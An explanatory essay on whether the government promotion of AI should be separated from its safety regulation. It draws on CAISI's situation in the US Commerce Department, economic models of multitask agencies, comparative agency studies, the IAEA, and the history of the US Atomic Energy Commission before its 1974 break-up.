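# Separating the promotion of AI from its safety regulation

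## What it means to separate promotion from safety regulation

The separation of promotion from safety regulation is the principle that officials who help an industry grow should not also decide whether its products are safe. The United States applied this principle to nuclear power in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both jobs. Governments now have to choose whether to separate the two jobs for artificial intelligence.

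In the United States, a small federal office tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for abilities that could endanger the public, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Department of Commerce. *About Commerce* gives the department's mission as creating "the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities" and describes the department as "the voice of business in the Federal Government". Suppose the office found that a leading American model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The finding would go up to a cabinet secretary whose department speaks for business. The choice is whether it should go there or to someone with no interest in how well the model sells.

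The office has changed its name twice. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most documents about the office call it CAISI.

### Four definitions

*Promotion* is official work to make an industry grow, such as funding, export help, advocacy, faster approvals and the removal of rules. For example, a town council promotes a new restaurant by renting it a shop front cheaply and printing its name in the tourist brochure.

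*Safety regulation* means setting binding safety requirements, checking compliance and imposing consequences, including refusing permission or ordering a shutdown. A hygiene inspector who can close a restaurant's kitchen is a safety regulator. The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a treaty on civil nuclear power plants, gives a fuller legal list. Its Article 7 obliges each member state to provide for national safety requirements, a licensing system that bans running a plant without a licence, inspection and assessment, and enforcement, up to and including revoking the licence. An inspector with no enforcement powers does only part of this job.

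A *dual mandate* is a legal or practical duty on one body both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. In the town, a licensing officer would have a dual mandate if the job were both to fill the empty shops on the high street and to inspect the kitchens. Even if no by-law mentions promotion, the duty to promote exists in practice when the mayor judges the officer by the number of openings. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI a similar pair of tasks, announcing that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure. The term applies only loosely to CAISI, which makes no binding rules, but there is the same tension between evaluating and enhancing.

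*Structural separation* means placing promotion and safety regulation in different organisations, whether inside one department or outside it. For example, a town that promotes its restaurants and inspects their kitchens could hand the inspections to a county health office and keep the promotion. For nuclear power, separation is a treaty obligation. Article 8 of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* requires "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". The word "utilization" means the rule covers a state-owned company that runs reactors as well as a ministry that promotes them. The same article requires that the regulator have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. It does not define how much separation is "effective", and the treaty's main check is peer review, in which each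 state reports on what it has done and the other members discuss the report at meetings no more than three years apart.

### Degrees of separation

Governments can separate the promotion of AI from its safety regulation in several ways, which differ mostly in the rank of the person who settles conflicts between the two.

1. One official does both. The licensing officer weighs the new restaurant against the dirty kitchen alone, and nobody else need ever learn that there was a conflict.
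2. Separate staffs work under one head. The inspectors write their own reports, but the head of the agency reads those reports beside the promoters' and decides which side wins.
3. Separate agencies sit in one department. Each has its own director, and a dispute between them goes to the minister.
4. Separate departments hold the two jobs. Two ministers disagree, and the cabinet or the president has to choose.
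5. A commission outside any department regulates. Its members typically serve fixed terms and decide by vote, and a minister who dislikes the result has to go to court or to the legislature.

The further down this list a government goes, the harder it becomes to hide a disagreement. Two ministers who disagree leave a record in their letters, which an official who overrules their own doubts does not. This doesn't prove that separation leads to better decisions.

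A body's place on the list can depend on whether it is judged by the organisation chart or by its tasks. On the chart, CAISI and the Commerce Department's promotional bureaus are separate units in one department, but CAISI's tasks place it nearer the top of the list. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risk alongside the job of representing the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. One small office therefore does both safety work and advocacy for an industry.

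Moving a safety body to another department does not necessarily separate it from promotion either. According to Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because the department's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. But the Department of Energy, one candidate to house it, has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it also has reason to want the industry to do well.

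### How a growth duty undoes a separation

A legislature can also bring promotion back into a separate safety regulator without reorganising it. Britain's growth duty legally requires listed regulators to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. Suppose the county health office, now separate from the town's promotional work, came under such a duty. The inspector could still close the kitchen, but the owner could complain that the inspector gave too little thought to jobs and trade, and the inspector would need an answer ready. The inspector would again have to weigh growth against safety, a task that separation had passed to more senior officials.

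There is some evidence that this matters. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, compared how the UK regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions. UK medicines regulators have a secondary aim of supporting an "enabling environment" for the pharmaceutical industry. Smakman and Davies concluded that such aims can weaken a regulator's work on safety while bringing the public little benefit. Their case studies draw on interviews, workshops and literature reviews in one country, so they are better evidence that secondary aims put pressure on safety work than of how large that pressure is.

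Defenders of the growth duty can fairly point out that a duty to "have regard to" growth is weaker than a duty to pursue it. An inspector who considers the restaurant's payroll and closes the kitchen anyway has obeyed the law. The duty probably doesn't change most decisions. Any harm it does would be in close cases, where the evidence of danger is incomplete and the drawbacks of a refusal are obvious.

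### Separation is not independence

Separating promotion from safety regulation means that the regulator does not also have the job of promoting AI. People often confuse this with independence, which means that ministers or a president cannot direct the regulator's decisions in individual cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, covers separation under "role clarity" in its principles for governing regulators, and independence under "preventing undue influence and maintaining trust".

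A regulator can be separate from promotion without being independent of politicians, or independent without being separate. The US Environmental Protection Agency belongs to no department and has no duty to promote chemicals or power stations, but it takes orders from the president, who can dismiss its head at any time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority decides individual cases without ministers, but since 2023 it has had a secondary objective of helping the British economy compete and grow.

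Recent events at CAISI involve the same distinction. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a Reuters story from October, cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, two unnamed former officials described a request that CAISI staff report informally to a White House office.

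The change makes the testers less independent, because the president's own aides would direct their work. Critics told the Associated Press that findings could be changed or muted to suit the technology industry, while others saw a chance of more prominence and perhaps more money. The change also puts the testers further from the voice of business, but the gain in separation is doubtful because the White House promotes the industry too. Reuters noted that Trump had that month given his new AI czar, Jay Clayton, the task of coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in the technology.

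### Four tests

A body's formal position therefore does little to determine whether safety regulation is separate from promotion. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) makes the same point about independence, stating, "What makes an independent regulator is not simply institutional design." An arrangement is better judged by what the body can do and has done, and four questions cover most of this.

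1. Can the body find out about a danger? It needs access to the plant, aircraft or model, and staff who understand what they are looking at. It also needs to hear about accidents. The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* makes plant operators report significant incidents to the regulator in good time, and a body without such a rule depends on goodwill, leaks and newspapers.
2. Does it publish what it finds? If only a minister sees a warning, the minister can sit on it. Once the warning is public, legislators, customers and courts can act even where the body itself cannot.
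3. Can it legally say no? This is a question about statutes: whether the body may refuse a licence, suspend one, order a recall or stop a release.
4. Has it said no at a cost to the industry? Here the evidence has to be a real decision, such as a reactor kept shut or an aircraft grounded, that lost somebody money.

The last of these matters most, because a power that nobody uses does not constrain the industry. It is also the easiest to misread. A regulator that companies fear may seldom refuse anything, because they fix their problems before they apply. A low number of refusals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the regulator ever learned of a serious danger and let the work continue. Frequent refusals don't prove good judgement either, since the regulator may be slow or timid.

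Answers can also be partial, as they are on publication. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and ABC News described the office in November as having stopped publishing its research. Yet NIST lists among the office's news an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI has therefore not stopped publishing entirely, though the exception concerns a foreign competitor. CBS News also found, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

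### Testing and enforcing

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), can test models but cannot block their release. Much of their work is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the public can use it. They report the results to the developer and the government, and the developer decides what to do about them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model can do without them. This gives testers good access, but the agreements aim at "voluntary product improvements", and Transformer points out that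 nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. The hacking tests that the White House finalized in August 2026 are also voluntary, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. ABC News compared CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data, writes national standards and can order a manufacturer to recall a dangerous car.

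A body that only tests may be good at finding dangers, perhaps better than an enforcer, since a company has less to fear from showing it a flaw. By design it has no legal power, so it can never refuse anything against the industry's interests. Any refusals must come from another body. Promotion can still damage the testing body's work if findings are softened or left unpublished. When the US government used export controls in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the Department of Commerce made the formal decision. CAISI appears to have tested the technology only days earlier, and according to Transformer, its evaluations had little influence on what happened.

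## Why one body may do both jobs badly, and why some keep them together

An official with a dual mandate may neglect safety without being corrupt or lazy. A superior can count the results of promotion, such as factories opened and licences issued, but good safety work mostly prevents accidents, which are hard to count. Economists' standard model of this problem provides the main theoretical argument for separation. The same reasoning also provides an argument against separation, because officials who answer only for safety have incentives that can lead to mistakes too.

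### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is about an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them well. Its first example is schools that pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expect these teachers to drill the basic skills that the tests cover and to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In the main version of the model, the worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. If the employer pays a rate α₁ for measured results on the first task and α₂ on the second, the worker puts every hour into the task with the higher rate, and does some of both only if the rates are equal. The employer could raise α₂ to draw effort to the second task, but if that task is hard to measure, a high α₂ makes the worker's pay depend largely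 on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want extra money for that. The employer may do better to lower α₁ instead. In the extreme case, the best contract is a fixed wage, even though the first task is easy to measure.

Governments seldom pay officials by results, so officials' incentives have to come from credit with their superiors. The town licensing officer, for example, both fills empty shops and inspects kitchens. An hour of promotion is worth 1 point to the public, and the mayor always notices it, so it earns the officer 1 point of credit. An hour of inspection is worth 10 points because it prevents food poisoning, but the mayor notices it only 5% of the time, so it earns the officer 0.5 points on average.

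| How the officer spends 100 hours | Officer's credit | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| All on promotion | 100 | 100 |
| Half on each | 75 | 550 |
| All on inspection | 50 | 1,000 |

An officer who wants credit does no inspections, because for each hour moved from inspection to promotion, the officer gains half a point and the public loses nine.

Now the town hands inspection to a county health office and splits the 100 hours equally. The county's inspectors can't earn anything from promotion, so they inspect, because 0.5 points is better than zero. The public gets 550 points instead of 100. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it more or by removing the rewards for competing work. Separation removes the competing rewards. In their model, an employer dividing many small tasks between two workers does best by giving the easily measured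 tasks to one worker and the rest to the other.

But separating the jobs doesn't make inspections easier to notice. An inspector who earns 0.5 points for an hour of inspection but loses 0.6 to effort and quarrels with restaurant owners will stay in the office. The town could also leave both jobs with one officer and publish every inspection report. If the mayor then notices more than 10% of inspections, an hour of inspection earns the officer more than an hour of promotion. The numbers are invented, and the argument is weaker where officials care about safety for its own sake.

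### Why a safety-only body may refuse too much

A body that answers only for safety hears a lot about the products it wrongly approved but little about those it wrongly refused. People hurt in an accident know they were harmed and whom to blame, while people who would have gained from a product that never reached the market usually don't know what they missed. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar problem in which workers who own their equipment may use it too cautiously or spend too much time maintaining it.

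Suppose an agency must approve AI models before release, and two are waiting. Each would bring the public benefits worth 50. Model A has a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs 1,000, so its expected harm is 20. Model B has a 10% chance of causing the same accident, so its expected harm is 100. On average, the public would gain from A and lose from B.

An agency responsible only for safety takes all the blame for accidents and gets no credit for AI's benefits. An agency that also promotes AI gets full credit for the benefits but only, say, a quarter of the blame, because an accident may come years later, after the officials have left.

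| Expected result of approval | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| For the public | +30 | −50 |
| For a safety-only agency | −20 | −100 |
| For a dual-mandate agency | +45 | +25 |

The safety-only agency refuses both models and the dual-mandate agency approves both, so each gets one wrong. If models like A and B are equally common, the dual-mandate agency does more damage, because approving Model B loses the public 50, while refusing Model A forgoes only 30. If there are two or more models like A for every one like B, the safety-only agency does more damage. The dispute about over-caution is therefore partly about how often the refused products would have been safe, and partly about how bad the worst accident could be. If the harm from an accident were 10,000 instead of 1,000, refusing Model A would be right, which is one reason people who fear catastrophes from AI worry less about over-cautious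 regulators.

Regulators hear from people they refuse, and a legislature can make sure of it. Congress has told the Food and Drug Administration to review drugs promptly as well as ensure that they are safe and effective. A deadline gives a regulator some reason to care about lost benefits without asking it to help drug companies grow. But it doesn't remove the problem of excessive caution, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has no promotional job, regularly faces complaints that it is too cautious.

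### Careers and focused missions

The multitask model assumes that someone rewards officials for measured results. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) argues instead that officials work mainly for their reputations, hoping for promotion, re-election or a later job in industry. In its simplest version, an official's performance is talent multiplied by effort, x = θe, and outsiders see only x. If outsiders expect hard work on a task, they treat a good result as a sign of talent. An official who works 10% harder than they expect will look 10% more talented, and so has a reason to try. If they expect no effort on the task, they learn nothing about talent from the result, and the official has no reason to work on it. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling. For example, a government lawyer whose superiors look at the number of cases won has little reason to care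 whether the choice of cases makes economic sense.

An official with two tasks may do best to put all their effort into one, because a single clear success is enough to prove ability. Outsiders may also be unsure which task the official is pursuing, which Tirole calls a fuzzy mission, so they give less credit for success and attach less stigma to failure. For example, if a nuclear agency with a dual mandate licenses only one reactor in a year, outsiders may not know whether it is a strict regulator or a poor promoter, and its head can give whichever explanation is more convenient.

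Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) developed this idea further in *The economics of career concerns, part II*. In their model, multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, and fuzzy missions weaken them further. Agencies with several missions also receive less autonomy. If that is right, a dual mandate can also reduce a regulator's independence, because politicians who can't tell what an agency is trying to do have reason to supervise it more closely.

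After a split, the promoters may think about safety even less than before. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that agencies with a strong sense of mission give perfunctory attention to everything else. In one of Wilson's examples, diplomats take little interest in the security of their embassies. Tirole suggests that this neglect can be acceptable, because advocates of opposing causes each look for evidence that supports their own side, and the official above them can decide with better information than a single neutral agency would have gathered. This only works if that official listens to both sides.

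### Secondary goals and outside agencies

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied the multitask model to American federal agencies. An agency is most likely to neglect a goal that interferes with its main goal and that outsiders can't easily measure. Biber stresses that this can happen without capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, and even when officials want exactly what Congress wants. An agency's neglect of safety is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the industry had captured it.

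A body with both jobs will neglect one only if the two goals are what economists call substitutes, meaning that work on one makes the other harder. Some tasks are complements, which help with both. Testing what an AI model can do, for example, might help a ministry both spot dangers and reassure foreign buyers. But delaying the model's release until the tests are finished makes the two goals conflict again.

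An agency could in principle solve the problem itself by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal. Biber used the history of the US Forest Service, which critics accuse of putting timber ahead of its other duties, to argue that agencies often fail to do this. Habit and the professional outlook of staff who joined to pursue the main goal get in the way. Splitting the agency is not always practical either, because the goals may be too closely connected. For example, a forest's timber and wildlife occupy the same land, so two agencies cannot each manage that land alone.

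An alternative is to leave the decision with the same agency but give an outside agency a say in it. *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2005) describes agencies that take part in each other's decisions so that the decision-maker does not ignore certain goals. The outside agency's comments have little or no legal force, so it has to persuade or embarrass the decision-maker. Biber contrasts this with an outside agency that can block the decision. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service about actions that might wipe out a species, and citizens can sue agencies that don't comply. Such a veto is more effective, but it leads to more litigation and delay.

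Some evidence comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses private hydropower projects and receives recommendations on each one from fish and wildlife agencies. In 1986 Congress passed the Electric Consumers Protection Act, which told the commission to give wildlife equal consideration with power and to publish its reasons when it rejected a recommendation. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) examined 933 recommendations on 72 projects that the commission relicensed between 1980 and 1996. It found that the act substantially changed the commission's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. The results suggest that outside agencies have more influence with a statute like this behind them, which CAISI lacks, but one commission's dam licences are a narrow basis for a general rule.

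### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Stories about failed regulators can't show whether dual mandates generally cause trouble, because few people write about the dual-mandate agencies that did well. Carrigan (2012) compared agencies across the federal government in *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard thesis that became a book in 2017. Between 2002 and 2008, President George W. Bush's budget office scored nearly every federal programme. Carrigan took the part of each score that measured, from 0 to 100, whether a programme had met its goals, and combined these parts for 1,062 programmes into scores for 144 agencies.

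| What the agency does | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

After adjusting for agencies' funding and political leanings, Carrigan found that the mixed agencies scored about 9.5 points lower than the others. That difference is roughly a fifth of their average score and is unlikely to be due to chance.

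The details fit the multitask model rather badly. If easily measured work had drawn effort away from regulation, the mixed agencies should have scored poorly on their regulatory programmes and well on the rest. They scored 49.0 on regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest, which looks more like the general loss of focus that Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole describe. A staff survey gives this explanation slight support. In mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% in the other two groups. Carrigan calculated that this confusion accounts for only part of the gap.

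None of this proves that combining the jobs causes poor performance. Congress may give several jobs to agencies whose work is difficult anyway, and Carrigan could not compare the same agency before and after a change. Carrigan considered whether poor performance leads to reorganisation, but argued that this would hide the effect rather than create it, because the remaining mixed agencies would look better if politicians broke up the worst ones.

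The comparison is also not specifically about agencies that promote the industry they regulate, because the "other work" in the data includes grants, loans, research and services of every kind. The scores don't count accidents either. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted in its review of the book that a heavy-handed regulator might score well for efficiently destroying an industry. The scorers also worked for the president, and agencies with a conservative reputation did better. Going from an agency about as liberal as the Department of Labor to one about as conservative as the Department of the Interior added around 11 points, more than the gap for mixed agencies. Carrigan adjusted for this, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figures.

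### The case for keeping the jobs together

Carrigan's 2017 book, *Structured to Fail?*, distinguishes goals from tasks and does not conclude that governments should split every mixed agency. Two goals can conflict even when the work behind them needs the same people and information. The Federal Reserve, for example, sets American interest rates and supervises banks. When Congress considered separating those jobs in 2010, the Fed's chair, Ben Bernanke, and a former chair, Paul Volcker, testified that its expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks. Defenders added that supervision gave the Fed useful data for setting interest rates. Opponents of keeping the jobs together feared that it would set rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as a supervisor. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed and moved consumer protection to a new bureau with its own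 director.

The case for keeping both jobs in one body to pool expertise is probably strongest where experts are scarce. A government with thirty people who understand frontier models may get more from one office of thirty than from two offices of fifteen. Companies may also talk more freely to regulators whose job includes helping them.

A single body can also weigh costs against benefits. An agency that got full credit for benefits and full blame for accidents would approve Model A and refuse Model B, which neither agency in the earlier example does. But it is hard to ensure that the agency gets the full blame, because a minister gives little weight to accidents that happen after they leave office.

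Some agencies do both jobs but keep their regulators and promoters apart. Carrigan argues that this separation reduces the confusion between goals but also prevents the cooperation that justified combining the jobs, and traces both effects in the history of the US offshore drilling regulator. In its review, the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a research centre at George Washington University, highlights the costly cycle that Carrigan found there. Politicians create a combined agency to improve coordination, break it up when one goal seems to have suffered, and may combine the jobs again when coordination fails.

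### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The best-known international body with a dual mandate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology in power stations, cancer treatment and farming. It also sends inspectors to check that governments do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Separate departments handle the assistance and the inspections, under one director general. The inspections do not cover accident risks, and the agency cannot shut a plant. If a government breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

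The two jobs support each other because the agency needs governments' consent to inspect, and technical help gives them a reason to consent. Suppose a government rates the nuisance of inspection at 3 points and the value of technical help at 5. It would refuse inspection alone but accept both together, for a net gain of 2 points. Other countries then get an inspection they could not otherwise have had.

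Civilian nuclear assistance can also increase the risk of weapons development, which the inspectors are there to detect, because much of the knowledge behind a civilian programme is useful for a military one. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) both report a link between such assistance and later efforts to obtain weapons. The link is hard to interpret, since a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian assistance.

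Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, cite both studies in considering whether the IAEA's combination of promotion and control holds lessons for AI. They see today's hopes and fears about AI as similar to those about nuclear technology. An international AI body modelled on the IAEA might offer poorer countries computing power and training, and inspect their data centres in return. It would also face the IAEA's difficulty, because the computing power it provided could support the dangerous work its inspectors were looking for.

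The case for such a bargain is much weaker inside a single country. The IAEA has to offer governments something because it cannot compel them to admit inspectors. A national legislature can order a company to admit inspectors, so it need not have them promote the company's products in return. In the United States, CAISI's tests are voluntary, which puts it in a position more like the IAEA's, but Congress could pass a law making them mandatory.

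## The Atomic Energy Commission and its break-up in 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the American nuclear programme from 1947 to January 1975. It built the country's nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it also had a dual mandate over civilian power, encouraging companies to build reactors and deciding whether those reactors were safe. In 1961 the AEC gave its safety staff their own chain of command. In 1974 Congress abolished the agency anyway and divided its work between two new ones. Distrust of the dual mandate was one reason, but President Nixon also wanted the AEC's laboratories for a national programme of energy research.

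### How the dual mandate arose

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the five civilian commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of the laboratories and factories that had made the wartime bombs, and made national defence their overriding aim. The 1946 Act also banned private companies from owning reactors or nuclear materials, according to *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Gross, 1976), a law-journal study of the AEC's break-up. The AEC therefore had no private industry to promote or regulate.

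By 1954 more than twenty other countries had started atomic programmes. Congress wanted nuclear electricity at competitive prices and thought private companies would develop it faster than the government alone. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the AEC license electricity companies to own and run reactors, while the AEC continued to pay for reactor research and kept legal ownership of all nuclear materials. A company that wanted a reactor therefore dealt with the same agency as its research sponsor, fuel supplier and safety inspector.

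The 1954 Act required the AEC to protect public health and safety but did not define how safe a reactor had to be. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC's regulators tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back the industry's growth. The conflict between promotion and regulation therefore came up in every safety rule, not just in occasional licence disputes. John Palfrey, a law professor who later became an AEC commissioner, saw the problem in 1956. Gross quotes his remark that "Congress tried to have its cake and eat it, too".

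Congress supervised the AEC mainly through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the 1946 Act had also created. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives and, unlike most joint committees, could send bills to both chambers. The AEC had to keep it fully informed, and few congressional committees have known as much about an agency. But its leading members wanted more reactors, and sooner, so the main congressional oversight of the AEC's safety work came from people who also wanted the industry to grow. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, co-sponsored a bill in 1956 for the government to build large power reactors itself because private companies were moving too slowly. He was still on the committee in 1974 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974).

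### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked to build the Fermi 1 reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a design that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and nobody had yet built one of that size. The AEC had already accepted the project into a programme that helped companies with research and waived their fuel charges.

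In June the AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it did not have enough information to be confident that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an American group that supports new reactor designs, says the AEC withheld this report from both the Joint Committee and the governor of Michigan. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking ceremony while the licence application was still under review. The AEC then issued a "conditional" construction permit.

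The AEC had learned of a possible danger, concealed the warning and approved the plant. It argued that the companies would still need a second licence to run the reactor, and would have to settle the advisers' doubts before they got it. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1961, by seven votes to two. Licensing in two stages is a reasonable way to treat a new technology, because some safety questions can only be answered by building something. Its weakness is that refusing an operating licence is more expensive than refusing a construction permit, because the company has already built the power station.

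Congress responded in 1957 with a law that made the advisory committee permanent, required it to review every power reactor and made its reports public. Fermi 1 started up in 1963, and in October 1966 some of its fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody was hurt. The advisers had asked for more evidence and had not predicted this fault, so the accident doesn't show that the AEC should have refused the permit.

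### Separate staffs under the same commissioners

Critics soon wanted to take some safety work away from the AEC. In 1959 The Harvard Crimson welcomed a committee's recommendation that the federal health department set radiation standards instead. Some critics believed the radiation dose the AEC called safe reflected its policies more than the evidence.

The AEC tried a smaller change in March 1961. Until then, its licensing staff had worked under a general manager who was also responsible for developing reactors. The commissioners appointed a Director of Regulation who reported directly to them, so the regulatory and development staffs were separate but still worked under the same commissioners.

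Although the AEC promoted nuclear power, its safety staff stopped a project in at least one case, at a real cost to the owner. In the early 1960s the Pacific Gas and Electric Company planned a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, close to the San Andreas fault, and dug a large hole for it. The advisory committee thought the company could build there safely. In October 1964 the AEC's regulatory staff disagreed, because they doubted that the design would survive a big earthquake, and the company gave up the site within days.

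According to Gross, critics accepted that the staffs were separate but objected that the same five commissioners had the final say over both promotion and regulation. They also pointed to the friendships and consulting work that tied the commissioners to nuclear scientists. The commissioners' workload was also a problem. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill that abolished the AEC, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), explains that the AEC's development work was so much larger than its regulatory work that the commissioners needed a director to run regulation day to day.

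The public could take part in licensing, but many who did thought the AEC had already decided. A company first applied for a construction permit, and the regulatory staff and the advisory committee reviewed its application for about a year. A three-member board then held a compulsory public hearing, where local residents and campaign groups, known as intervenors, could offer evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The company later needed an operating licence, which required a hearing only if an affected person asked for one. By the first hearing, the staff had usually settled their differences with the company, and the company had already spent heavily on land and equipment. Intervenors called the process a "stacked deck", and the AEC rarely refused a permit.

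The staff may have made companies fix their designs during that year of review, which would explain some of the low refusal rate. The companies complained that intervenors caused delays, but Gross cites a Federal Power Commission survey of 28 nuclear plants due to open in 1973, which attributed 84 plant-months of delay to poor labour productivity, 68 to late equipment and only 9 to legal challenges.

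### The unpublished accident study

Companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress also limited their liability. While Congress was considering the limit, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which the AEC owned, estimated how bad an accident could be. The AEC published their worst case, which was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

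In 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven to update the 1957 study, because Congress would soon have to renew the limit and companies were planning much larger reactors. The new drafts put the worst case at about 45,000 deaths and suggested that contamination could cover an area the size of Pennsylvania. AEC officials hoped to pair these figures with a calculation showing how unlikely such an accident was, but the scientists could not produce a probability they trusted. The AEC never finished the update. In a 1965 letter, it told the Joint Committee that the damage could be worse than the 1957 study had estimated, but it did not give the new numbers. It released the documents only in 1973, after a lawyer for opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue.

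The AEC had some reason to withhold the drafts. They assumed that almost every safety system would fail at once, and newspapers would probably have printed the death toll without mentioning that assumption. But the AEC had published the 1957 study, which relied on similarly extreme assumptions. The agency wanted companies to order large reactors, which gave it an obvious reason to treat the second study differently. Oversight by the Joint Committee did not help, because its leaders had the same reason to avoid alarming the public.

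### Calvert Cliffs

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, requiring federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC applied the act narrowly. Its licensing boards did not have to consider environmental questions unless someone raised them at the hearing, and they relied on other agencies' certificates for water pollution.

Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which would discharge warm water into Chesapeake Bay, challenged these rules. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading made "a mockery of the Act". The court required the AEC to assess environmental harm itself and weigh it in each licensing decision, including for many plants already under construction. Licensing slowed sharply for more than a year.

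In the other episodes, the AEC mishandled warnings it had received, but at Calvert Cliffs it had written rules that excused it from looking for environmental problems. Agencies with no promotional job also resisted the new environmental law, so the dual mandate can't be the only cause. But the AEC openly defended parts of its rules as a way to avoid delaying new power stations, which was a promoter's concern.

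James Schlesinger, who became chairman that August, decided not to appeal. In October he told nuclear executives that the AEC existed to serve the public interest and that they should fight their own political battles. The speech showed that a chairman could push a dual-mandate agency towards regulation. But the law had not changed, and Schlesinger left in January 1973 to run the Central Intelligence Agency.

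### The hearings on emergency cooling

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break instead of reaching the simulated core. The results showed that the computer models used to predict success were unreliable. They did not prove that the emergency systems would fail, because the test equipment differed a lot from a real reactor.

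The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971, and intervenors attacked them in one licensing case after another. The AEC then held a single national hearing. According to Buck, a historian at the Department of Energy, its sessions took up six months between January 1972 and July 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group founded by academics in Massachusetts, questioned the AEC's witnesses at length.

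The most damaging evidence came from the AEC itself. Internal documents and testimony showed that two of its regulatory engineers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had doubted that the interim rules had a sound basis. Researchers at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory shared some of these doubts. The public learned how serious the disagreement within the AEC was only because outsiders could demand documents and cross-examine staff.

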